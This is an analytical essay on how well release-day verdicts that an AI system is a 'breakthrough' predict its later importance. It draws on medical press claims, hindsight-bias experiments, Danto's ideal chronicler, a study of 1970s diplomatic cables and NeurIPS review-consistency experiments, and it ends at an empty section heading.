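# How reliable are judgments, made at release, that an AI system is a breakthrough?

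## What it means to call a release a breakthrough, and how the call can be scored

A release-day verdict is a judgment of an AI system's importance made within days or weeks of its release, before anyone can know its effects. Developers, outside researchers, journalists and investors all issue such verdicts, and the most favourable ones usually call the system a "breakthrough". When a system first comes out, people trying to estimate how near transformative AI is (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did) have little else to go on. To learn how far to trust these verdicts, they have to compare old ones, on AI and on earlier inventions, with what happened.

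Two British newspaper stories show how differently such calls can end. In January 1995 *The Independent* reported an "ultimate allergy shot", a vaccine that its maker expected to sell in Britain in five years. In April *The Times* reported an injectable material for mending broken bones. Bailey and Balls traced both in *Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press* (2020). Doctors use the bone material, but only for specific purposes. The vaccine did not work in human trials, and 25 years later no regulator had approved a general vaccine against allergy.

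### Capability jump and consequence

People who call a system a breakthrough usually make two claims. One is that the system shows a capability jump, meaning it far exceeds what earlier systems could do, whatever effect it later has. The other concerns its consequence, meaning its eventual effect on later research, the economy or society.

In principle, observers can check a capability jump quickly. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By that measure, computer chess jumped a little over five years in 2007. The method still requires judgment about how to extend the old trend. Very large jumps are uncommon. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events, across all of technology, that were robustly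 worth more than a century of previous progress on at least one interesting metric, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain.

In mathematics the check can take less than a day. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge published the formal proof the same day, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

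A release's consequences take longer to establish. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI, some of them with Lean certificates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. Yet in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results and noted that hardly any human had yet understood the proofs. He has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once people understand them. That forecast is reasonable, but the Lean certificates have no bearing on it.

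For decades, scholars of innovation have failed to separate the claim that an invention is novel from the claim that it has a large impact. Verhoeven, Kovacs and colleagues (2025), in *More or the same?*, analysed 4,407 articles that use the labels "radical", "breakthrough", "discontinuous" or "disruptive", and read 60 of the most cited closely. A fifth of those 60 gave no definition. The rest relied on novelty, impact or both, with no consistent link between the label and the meaning. This matters because an invention can be novel without changing anything, or change a great deal with little novelty. Verhoeven and colleagues explain this by looking at series of related inventions. The invention that introduces a new principle often has little direct effect, because many problems must be solved before it leads to a usable product, and the large effect may come from a minor modification years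 later. Products that rearrange well-understood components can spread much faster.

*When is an invention really radical?* (Dahlin and Behrens, 2005) defines a successful radical invention as one that is novel, unique and influential on later technology. An observer can judge novelty and uniqueness before the product reaches the market, but can judge influence only later. The paper's test identified 6 of 581 tennis-racket patents granted between 1971 and 2001, and industry experts regarded two of the six, the oversized and the wide-body racket, as radical.

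### Precision, recall and base rate

Once the outcomes are known, every release falls into one of four groups. A hit is a release that observers hailed and that proved consequential. A false alarm is one they hailed but that came to little. A miss is one they ignored or dismissed but that proved highly consequential. A correct dismissal is one they rightly passed over.

Suppose that 1,000 systems appear and 10 prove consequential. Observers catch 8 of the 10, and they wrongly hail 5% of the other 990.

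| | Proved consequential | Proved of little consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a breakthrough | 8 hits | about 50 false alarms | about 58 |
| Not called one | 2 misses | about 940 correct dismissals | about 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of consequential releases that observers called breakthroughs at the time, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of called releases that proved consequential, here 8 out of about 58, or 14%. The base rate is the share of all releases that prove consequential, here 1%. These observers miss few consequential releases and seldom call an inconsequential one a breakthrough, yet about six out of seven of their breakthrough calls are wrong. Inconsequential releases are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than hits.

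If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of inconsequential releases that observers wrongly hail, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the base rate is 10% instead of 1%, 100 of the 1,000 releases prove consequential. Observers with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before catch 80 of them and raise 45 false alarms among the other 900, so their precision is 64%. A critic who compared the two sets of observers by precision alone would wrongly think the second set far more discerning. At the 1% base rate, catching all ten consequential releases would raise precision only to 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 24%.

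Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse guide. The observers in the table are right about 95% of the time, but someone who never called a release a breakthrough would be right 99% of the time with a recall of zero.

The base rate depends on what counts as "consequential" and which releases are included. It was about 1% for the racket patents. *Are cancer patients better off if they participate in clinical trials?* cites an industry analysis of 2006 to 2015 in which cancer drugs entering their first human trials had about a 5% chance of eventual approval. For AI, the rate would be far lower among all uploaded models than among the flagship releases of large laboratories.

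Precision has been measured for breakthroughs reported in medicine. Bailey and Balls found 27 "breakthroughs" from animal research in the British national press of 1995, including the bone material and the allergy vaccine. They scored one as a success, three as partial successes, three as inconclusive and 20 as failures, so precision was 4%, or 15% with the partial successes included. Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, and some of the scoring is strict. A gene therapy for cancer counts as a failure although China has approved one of its kind, while a daffodil extract for Alzheimer's disease, also approved in only some countries, counts as a partial success. But a study of scientific journals also found a low success rate. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*,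 followed 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 whose text claimed new therapeutic or preventive promise. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had reached a randomised trial, five had a licence, and doctors were using one extensively.

Neither study can measure recall, because both start from findings that people praised and leave out those they overlooked. Low precision also doesn't prove that the praise was worthless, since unpraised findings may have done even worse. Testing this requires a comparison group, and the US Food and Drug Administration has created one by designating some drugs "breakthrough therapies" during development. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reviews the results, which conflict. In a sample of nine cancer drugs, those with the designation showed high benefit, but a comparison of 58 new drugs found no significant difference in tumour response, or in the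 time before the disease worsened, between drugs with and without the designation.

### Obstacles to a fair score

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was foreseeable. The founding experiments date from 1975 and are described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group was not told the ending. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as the true one. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an ending happened thought it more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students given no ending put the probability of a British victory at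 34%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Three of the four endings were false, so the students could hardly have been relying on real knowledge of the war.

Fischhoff asked a new set of students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but this did not help much, and the gap was still 9.2 points. Unlikely endings distorted the estimates more, which is a problem for anyone studying rare successes. The ending students read also affected how they judged the evidence. Those who read that the British won gave great weight to British officers having learned caution after early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkas won thought this rather irrelevant. A scorer reading old reviews of a now-famous system runs the same risk, because a sentence that proved right is easier to notice than the doubts around it.

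Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. In one of the failures, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians. They found no reliable difference, and only a small effect when they pooled all the comparisons. However, Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight bias*, count more than 800 papers on the subject and cite evidence of the bias among young and old, in several countries, and in fields from labour disputes to medical diagnosis. The size of the effect in Fischhoff's design is doubtful, but the case for scoring verdicts from documents written at the time, and never from recollection, does not depend on the effect being large.

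Selective memory biases the choice of which verdicts to score, before any scoring begins. Histories of computing often mention that the *New York Times* gave the transistor only a few paragraphs in 1948, but they leave out the thousands of gadgets that reporters rightly ignored. Selected successes can mislead people too. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* reports an experiment in which hand-picked examples swayed people's bets even when those people admitted that the examples were biased. A list of famous blunders, however long, lacks the totals needed to calculate precision or recall.

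The outcome of some releases is still open. The disappointed verdicts on OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, date only from August 2025. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues waited about twenty years for their outcomes, though they found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to get one. Counting undecided cases as failures may make the enthusiasts look less accurate than they turn out to be, while leaving those cases out favours releases that take effect quickly.

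Breakthroughs in AI are also hard to judge because the standard changes over time. Getting software to read printed text was once a central problem of artificial intelligence and is now ordinary engineering. AI100's *Defining AI*, from a 2016 Stanford panel, describes this pattern, known as the "AI effect": people get used to a new technology and stop regarding it as AI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name a feat that would change their minds, see an AI system perform it, and name another. Aaronson suggests imagining that the news had been sent back twenty years and asking what one would have made of it then. It is a good question, but Fischhoff's students were poor at this kind of reconstruction, so a written prediction from 2006 would be better evidence.

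People who seem to change their standard after a result are sometimes applying one they already held, so scoring should depend on whether the standard was on record beforehand. In April, months before OpenAI released its 372 results, Bessis (2026) argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematics exists to produce understanding and that theorems alone are not its product. Someone who held that view in the spring can discount an unreadable proof in the autumn without changing their standard.

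### Who issues the verdicts

Developers know most about a new system and have the most to gain from praise of it. Most of the measured evidence again comes from medicine. Bailey and Balls cite an analysis of 462 press releases from leading British universities, which found that 36% of those on animal research made exaggerated inferences about humans. *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* describes company press releases in which senior doctors give glowing endorsements to drugs with minimal gains. AI companies compete for credit as well as sales. After an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow with a million-dollar prize, OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Anthropic's Alpöge, gave substantially different accounts of who contributed what.

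Outside researchers are the best judges of a capability jump among people with no share in the product, but they have a stake too. OpenAI's 372 results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard for computers even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, was one of the people best placed to assess the proof, and she had worked towards one for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written but thought there was a lot to learn from it. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the whole release. Aaronson thought the wish to keep AI away from open problems reflected little more than mathematicians' "narrow career interests".

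Journalists need stories that editors will print. Goozner, in *What Are the Roles and Responsibilities of the Media*, recalls that medical breakthroughs could reach page one and that news magazines supported their finances with cover stories about them. *What cancer research makes the news?* found that 15 of the 20 journal articles with the most news mentions had press releases, and that reporters favoured novel or surprising topics, including LSD and pasta. Reporters who choose stories for their novelty get much of what they write about a finding's importance from the people who did the work.

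Investors can lose money if they are wrong, which ought to make them careful, but those who already hold shares in a company also profit when others share their enthusiasm. Backing a big hit also does more for their reputations than being careful. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) observe that managers and entrepreneurs who back a big hit win promotion, wealth and magazine covers. They use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Forecasters who overreact to weak signals make more extreme predictions than careful ones do, so they are over-represented among those who correctly predict an extreme event. The public remembers the hit and seldom goes back to count their false alarms.

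## Can significance be known at the time? The argument and a test on two million cables

Even an observer with perfect information and nothing to gain might be unable to tell how much a new event will matter. The American philosopher Arthur Danto made the best-known case for this in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). According to *Danto's Dialectic*, he was attacking a kind of philosophy that claims to know history as a whole, and he considered the idea of such knowledge incoherent. His argument also applies to much smaller claims, such as that a system released last week will change the economy. In 2019 researchers tested the argument on nearly two million American diplomatic messages. Their archive kept trivial messages as well as important ones, which makes it possible to calculate recall as well as precision.

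### The ideal chronicler

Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who learns of everything the moment it happens, including what goes on in people's minds, and writes it all down at once, but cannot see the future. In 1618 the chronicler could have recorded exactly how rebels in Prague threw Habsburg officials out of a window, but could not have written "the Thirty Years War begins", because nobody yet knew that a war would follow and last thirty years. Nor could the chronicler have recorded Isaac Newton's birth as the birth of a famous scientist.

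Statements like these describe an event by referring to later ones, and Danto called them narrative sentences. "This AI system is consequential" is a narrative sentence too, because it refers to the system's later effects. The ideal chronicler could write "This system shows a capability jump" on the day of release, because it doesn't refer to anything later, so Danto's argument doesn't apply to it.

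*What did Danto show?*, a paper that disputes how much the argument proves, gives two reasons why people with all the available facts can still miss an event's significance. The first is that the outcome may still be open. When a group of animals splits off from its population, biologists cannot say whether a new species has begun, because that depends on many later generations. The second is that people may lack the concept they need. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and did not notice the scored rocks and perched boulders left by glaciers, though Darwin later thought these signs as plain as those of a house fire.

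Both reasons can apply to an AI release. Other developers have not yet decided what to build on it, and its most important use may be one nobody has thought of. *What did Danto show?* accepts that in such cases further investigation at the time cannot supply the eventual explanation, but says this matters little in practice. Everyone knows that some explanations have to wait, and scientists in other fields keep working despite the same limit.

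### Certainty and probability

Danto argues that a chronicler cannot know an event's significance at the time, because it depends on later events that the chronicler does not know. Even if he is right, the chronicler can still have good grounds for thinking one event more likely to matter than another. To conclude that judgments made at the time are worthless, one must also assume that the present gives no clue to the future, which is far too strong. Someone in 1618 who understood the rivalries within the Holy Roman Empire could reasonably have thought a major war more likely after the attack in Prague than after an ordinary riot.

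The clues vary greatly in strength. Nothing about Newton's birth pointed to physics, but a reader who could follow the *Principia* in 1687 had excellent reason to expect that Newton would be remembered. The argument rules out certainty, but we need evidence to find out how good probable judgments are.

Some critics think the thought experiment itself is faulty. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, argues that Danto confuses an event's properties with its relations to other events. On this view, the chronicler could know everything about the attack in Prague itself and lack only knowledge of the later events connected to it. *Philosophy of History Confusing Properties, Relations, Truth, and Knowledge* draws on the logician Gottlob Frege to argue that truths have no dates, so "the Thirty Years War began in 1618" did not become true later. If this is right, a release-day verdict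 can be correct from the start, even though nobody can confirm it for years. People ordinarily think of forecasts this way, and it fits the practice of scoring old verdicts against later outcomes.

### Building a test from diplomatic cables

Das reported in *Historical significance is extremely difficult to predict* that Danto's thesis stunned the social scientist Duncan Watts, who thought that, if true, it upset deep assumptions about human rationality. Watts found a way to test it when he met Matthew Connelly, a Columbia University historian with access to an electronic archive of the US State Department. Risi, Sharma, Shah, Connelly and Watts published the results in *Predicting history* (2019).

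In an ideal test, experts would rate the importance of every event as it happened, however trivial, and a second team would rate the same events decades later. Because that would take so long, the researchers instead used cables, which are messages between the State Department in Washington and its embassies and consulates. They had 1,952,029 cables from 1973, when the department began storing them electronically, to 1979, the last year then open to researchers. Most deal with routine matters such as officials' travel and embassy social functions. The researchers treated each cable as a separate event.

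The researchers estimated how important a cable had seemed to the people who wrote it by using 22 pieces of information attached to it, including its secrecy level and handling instructions. The label "Cherokee", for example, meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state, while other labels marked it as administrative or routine. Two historians familiar with the period read hundreds of cables closely, and the researchers then gave each of the 22 items a positive or negative weight. A cable's importance score was the sum of its weights.

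The measure of a cable's later importance was whether it had been selected for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history of American foreign policy. State Department historians compile the series decades after the events, and the law requires it to be a "thorough, accurate, and reliable" account. The historians had selected 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%.

### Why the results worsen as the archive grows

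The importance score did contain information. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian revolution and the second treaty limiting strategic arms. To measure performance over the whole archive, the researchers set a cut-off, treated every cable above it as a prediction that historians would select it, and calculated an F1 score. This combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in a single number between 0 and 1:

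F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The importance score had an F1 of 0.86 in a balanced sample, with one unselected cable for each selected one, but 0.05 in the full archive.

False alarms increased because there were more unimportant cables, while the cables' labels were as informative as before. For example, a fixed rule that catches 86 of every 100 selected cables and wrongly flags 14 of every 100 others would have a precision of 86% and an F1 of 0.86 in a balanced sample. In the full archive, there are 113,200 other cables for every 100 selected ones, and the same rule would wrongly flag about 15,850 of them. Precision would fall to about 0.5% and F1 to about 0.01. Risi and Sharma did better than this because they chose a new cut-off for each sample. A stricter cut-off removes many false alarms but also misses more of the selected cables.

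A useful comparison is someone who calls every cable historic. This person has perfect recall and, in the full archive, almost no precision.

| Unselected cables for each selected one | F1 of the importance score | F1 of calling every cable historic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.038 | about 9 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.020 | about 12 |
| 1,132 | 0.05 | 0.0018 | about 28 |

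As unimportant cables are added, the importance score performs worse in absolute terms, but its advantage over calling every cable important grows. Press coverage mostly left this out. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) reported that the score "corresponded only weakly" with the historians' choices, because in the full archive the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be selected than the lowest-scoring ones. But the average cable had less than a 0.1% chance of selection, so four percentage points is about 45 times the average.

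### The 1979 results

The researchers also built a stand-in for Danto's chronicler. They trained a machine-learning model, made up of many small decision trees, on the cables of 1973 to 1978 and the historians' selections from them. The model could use thousands of details about each cable, including its text, which another program had sorted into 500 topics. They tested the importance score and the trained model on 321,654 cables from 1979, of which historians had selected 168. The first four rows of the table give the counts for both, and the other rows are calculated from those counts.

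| | Importance score | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Correct dismissals | 320,733 | 321,313 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| F1 | 0.036 | 0.147 |
| Chance that a flagged cable was selected, compared with the average cable | 42 times | 258 times |

Historians selected 17 of the 770 cables flagged by the importance score for the official history, or one in 45, compared with one in 1,915 of all the cables from 1979. A flagged cable was therefore about 42 times as likely as average to be selected, yet treating the flags as firm predictions would have been wrong about 98% of the time. Which of these results matters more depends on how the flag is used. A diplomat who had given each flagged cable a 2% chance of selection would have been about right.

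The absence of a flag was much less informative. Historians selected one in 2,125 unflagged cables, so an unflagged cable was only about 10% less likely than average to be selected. If release-day verdicts on AI resemble these scores, praise should raise an estimate of a system's importance substantially, but indifference should hardly lower it.

Connelly told Scientific American that the many false alarms reflected "a kind of narcissism of the present". The table is poor evidence for that. The figure of 770 cables comes from the cut-off that the researchers chose because it gave the best F1, not from diplomats declaring those cables historic. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms and fewer hits. The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing the results for 1979, which makes both the importance score and the trained model look better than they are.

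The trained model's F1 was four times as high, mainly because it raised far fewer false alarms. It relied more on what a cable was about. The 25 false alarms with the highest importance scores were nearly all secret and often marked as extremely urgent or for the highest officials, and the top two described sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The trained model correctly did not flag those two, and it ranked cables about major negotiations and military strategy higher. Its highest-ranked hit concerned talks on Namibian independence. It also placed in the top 0.03% a cable entitled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge", which had no urgent marking and had gone to a wide readership.

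Only three cables were hits for both methods. Together the methods found 41 of the 168 selected cables, so combining them would have raised recall to 24%. But agreement between them was no guide to whether a cable was a hit, since 29 of the 32 cables that both flagged were false alarms.

The trained model also had the advantage of learning from historians' selections for 1973 to 1978, which they made decades later. An observer in 1979 could have studied only the volumes on much earlier periods, so the model's 13.5% precision is a generous estimate of what a well-informed contemporary could have achieved with the same methods.

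Users can also set the model to miss fewer important cables if they accept more false alarms. Scientific American reports a version that discards 96% of the cables and keeps 80% of those that historians selected. The remaining cables are 20 times as likely as the average cable to be important, though 98% or 99% of them are false alarms. Risi and Sharma suggest using such a model as an "artificial archivist" to reduce the number of documents that people have to read. Other researchers have searched the same cables for warning signals.

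### A cable on hiring gay staff

The trained model gave one cable the second-lowest score of any that historians selected. It belonged to a review of a State Department policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and its sender had marked it as administrative, so its labels also suggested it was unimportant. It was the only one of its kind in the official volumes for 1973 to 1979, so the model had no similar example to learn from. Scholars now see it as evidence of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

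There were clues to the cable's significance at the time, even though it looks like a perfect case for Danto, since that significance depends on what happened to gay rights afterwards and on what later historians cared about. ADST's *The Lavender Scare* (2015), which collects American diplomats' recollections, recounts that the State Department had dismissed 600 people on "morals charges" by the end of 1950. In 1973 a federal judge ruled that sexual orientation alone could not justify dismissal from federal employment, and two years later the Civil Service Commission announced it would consider gay and lesbian applicants case by case. A lawyer who followed these developments might have seen why a review of the hiring ban mattered. The miss is clear evidence that handling labels and past selections can reveal little about a new kind of event, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have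 recognised its importance.

The cable also shows that "historic" is ambiguous. Historians may select a document because it changed policy or because it illustrates a change that had other causes. Only a document that changed policy is consequential in the sense that matters for an AI release.

### Weaknesses in the two measures

Handling labels are an indirect record of what diplomats thought. A "secret" label limits who may read a cable and an urgent marking gets it read quickly, but neither is a forecast of what historians will say. A cable about a threatened embassy can be extremely urgent and still matter little to historians. The weights also drew on the reading of historians who knew how the 1970s had turned out, so the importance score may overstate how perceptive the diplomats were. Risi and Sharma acknowledge that the weights were subjective and would like to see other scoring rules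 tried.

Explicit predictions would be better evidence. *Predicting the Past* (2026) proposes that historians write down what they believe happened where records are missing, and check their accounts against documents found later. These predictions would be about what happened, not what will prove important, but they would be recorded before anyone knew the answer.

The official history is an imperfect measure of importance too. The sociologist Emily Erikson, who took no part in the study, pointed out to Scientific American that selection depended on the subjective judgment of a few historians. They are unlikely to have read all 1.95 million cables, and they had no reason to print every cable about the same negotiation. Risi and Sharma checked the trained model's 173 false alarms by hand and found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as its hits. Counting those 83 as correct would raise precision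 from 13.5% to 55% and F1 to about 0.24. This standard is very lenient, since a minor cable about an important negotiation would pass. Precision hardly changed when they instead counted flagged cables whose text loosely matched a selected one.

Many of the historians' selections for 1979 were also still unpublished. The State Department's *Status of the Foreign Relations of the United States Series* (2020) lists the volume on the Iranian revolution, covering January 1977 to November 1979, as still under declassification review. At least nine volumes covering part of 1979 were unpublished when the journal accepted the study in April 2019. This may partly explain why historians had selected only about 5 per 10,000 cables from 1979, compared with nearly 10 per 10,000 from the previous six years. Cables on the Iranian revolution had some of the highest importance scores, and any that historians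 had selected for the unpublished volume count as false alarms in the 1979 results. True precision was therefore probably higher than 2.2%, though the published figures do not show by how much.

### From cables to AI releases

Risi and Sharma conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", though they accept that their results contradict the claim that nothing about history can be predicted. They are pessimistic largely because there are so many unimportant events. Prominent AI releases are far fewer than diplomatic cables, and a much larger share of them prove consequential.

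The importance score wrongly flagged only about one in 427 of the cables that historians passed over. If judges of AI releases had the same false-alarm rate and the same 10% recall, about 30% of their breakthrough calls would be correct if one release in a hundred proved consequential, and about 83% if one in ten did. Those figures are almost certainly too optimistic. Most unimportant cables were easy to dismiss because they dealt with matters like travel arrangements, but an inconsequential flagship model from a large laboratory has much the same benchmark results and publicity as a consequential one.

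The 25 false alarms with the highest importance scores are a closer parallel to such a model. They came from well-placed people who had good reason to think the matter serious, and each scored higher than at least 151 of the 168 cables that historians selected.

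## Peer reviewers and prize committees against later citations

Reviewers at AI conferences are asked to do something close to predicting a paper's later importance, whereas nobody asked the diplomats of the 1970s to predict what historians would think important. Several experts read each new paper, usually without its authors' names, and score it before other researchers have had much chance to use it. The number of later papers that cite it is a common but rough measure of its importance.

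### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the conference now called NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. Beforehand, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) gives the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

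| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The two groups of reviewers disagreed on a quarter of the papers. Each accepted only about a quarter of what it read, so a rerun would replace about half the accepted papers.

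The two sides agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 they could recommend a paper for an oral or "spotlight" presentation, a distinction that went to about 3% of submissions. One side chose 29 papers and the other 25, and only three were on both lists. Chance would have produced fewer than one, so the choices were not entirely random, but when one side recommended a paper, the other did not 89% of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Judgments that a system is a breakthrough are more selective still, so they may be even more arbitrary.

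Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the chairs' first account of the results, describes how they showed senior reviewers the other committee's discussion of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the replies, the senior reviewers said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

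To find out how much of a score was personal opinion, Lawrence fitted a simple model to the 2014 reviews. The score *y* that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* is

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *f* is the quality on which reviewers agree, *b* is the reviewer's general generosity, and *e* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances of *f* and *e* were almost equal, at 1.28 and 1.27. Once generosity is removed, then, about half the variation in scores was subjective. The other half is not necessarily a measure of true quality, since reviewers can also share a fashion or a blind spot.

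### Scores and citations seven and ten years later

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, compared the reviewers' scores from 2014 with the citations each paper had collected seven years later. Across all submissions, papers with higher scores had clearly attracted more citations. But acceptance by a famous conference brings a paper more readers, so the decision itself could have caused part of the difference. They therefore looked at accepted and rejected papers separately.

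Among accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among rejected papers it was 0.22. The rejected group is incomplete, because a search for all 1,264 rejected papers found only 680, most of them published elsewhere. Lawrence repeated the comparison in May 2024, nearly ten years after the conference, and reports that there was still very little correlation among accepted papers and a slight one among rejected papers.

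Selection by the conference partly explains why review scores correlate weakly with later citations among accepted papers, so the weak correlation does not show that expert reviewers cannot tell an important paper from a forgettable one. The conference has rejected nearly all the low-scoring papers, and the remaining scores are close together. Small differences between them are mostly noise, while citations still vary enormously.

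A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If *r* is the correlation across all submissions, and *u* is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread in the whole pool, the correlation within the selected group is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top-scoring quarter, *u* is about 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies about 0.30 across all submissions and about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed correlation among accepted papers is 0.05, but with about 400 of them, sampling error could shift it by about 0.1 in either direction. Selection therefore accounts for much of the difference between the two correlations and might account for all of it.

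Conferences do not accept papers strictly by score, which further distorts comparisons between review scores and later citations. A low-scoring paper that gets in has usually impressed somebody for another reason, and that reason may also earn it citations. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes the same problem in research on grants, where most studies have outcomes only for funded projects.

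Even the corrected correlation of 0.30 is modest. At that level, a paper in the top tenth by score would have about a 22% chance of reaching the top tenth by citations, compared with 10% for a paper picked at random. More reviewers would help only a little. The two 2014 committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.54 with each other, and removing the noise behind that disagreement would raise the correlation with citations to about 0.4.

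### A lone enthusiast against the panel's average

To avoid the problem of selection, Wang studied only rejected papers. They came from ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes the scores of papers it rejects. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which ones the conference should have accepted if it had room for a few more.

Some research funders let a single reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, on the theory that averaging scores hides bold work. Wang tested this by ranking rejected papers by how far the highest score stood out from the others, after adjusting for the panel's average. When used to fill 10% more places, this method did about as well as a lottery. Taking the papers with the best average scores yielded work that ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations. The study did not support the idea that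 one excited expert has seen what the others missed, though it covers only the 70% of eligible rejections whose citations Wang could verify.

### Best papers and the test of time

Prize committees make a bolder judgment than reviewers, since they name one or two papers as the best of the year. In *Peer-Selected "Best Papers"*, Wainer, Eckmann and Rocha (2015) checked 338 such choices at 29 computer science conferences, where committees usually pick the winners before publication. They estimated the chance that a best paper would collect more citations than another paper from the same conference and year. It was 72% for the 12 conferences they looked up in the citation database Scopus and 78% for the 17 in Google Scholar, compared with about 50% if committees had chosen at random.

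In the Scopus group, 51% of the best-paper winners were among the most-cited tenth of their conference's papers, five times the base rate. If "consequential" means reaching that top tenth, the committees' precision was 51% and their recall only about 4%. Recall was low because they gave 168 prizes among 19,421 papers, so they could not have honoured more than a fraction of the top tenth.

Winners could be cited more partly because of the prize itself or because their authors are famous. Wainer and colleagues doubt that prizes bring many extra citations, since the advantage was no larger for recent winners and conference websites often did not list the winners. They also compared winners with other papers at the same conference that shared at least one author, and the winners were still cited more 74% of the time.

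NeurIPS was not among the 29 conferences, but it gives a Test of Time award to papers about a decade old, so its early and later prizes can be roughly compared. In 2024 the award went to two papers from 2014, the year of the two-committee experiment. One introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The other introduced sequence-to-sequence learning, which soon became the basis of machine translation. Neither won a prize in 2014, when the best-paper awards went to a paper on searching large collections of data and another on drawing random samples. The 2017 transformer paper, whose design underlies today's language models, also won no best-paper award there.

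These omissions are weaker evidence against the committees than they seem. The 2014 conference accepted 414 papers and gave two prizes. If the prizes had been drawn at random, there would have been about a 1% chance that either of the later winners got one, so a committee ten times better than chance would still have missed both 90% of the time. The committee was also choosing only among papers that reviewers had already accepted, which included both later winners.

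Word2vec is the more awkward case for reviewers, who at first misjudged it. It represents each word as a list of numbers, chosen so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, lists it with the transformer among the few contributions that reshaped the field. ICLR rejected the first word2vec paper in 2013, although its lead author, Tomas Mikolov, later recalled that the conference accepted about 70% of submissions that year. NeurIPS accepted a follow-up paper a few months later and gave it the Test of Time award in 2023. In the NeurIPS experiments, when one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it about one time in six.

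### Recent studies of reviewers and authors

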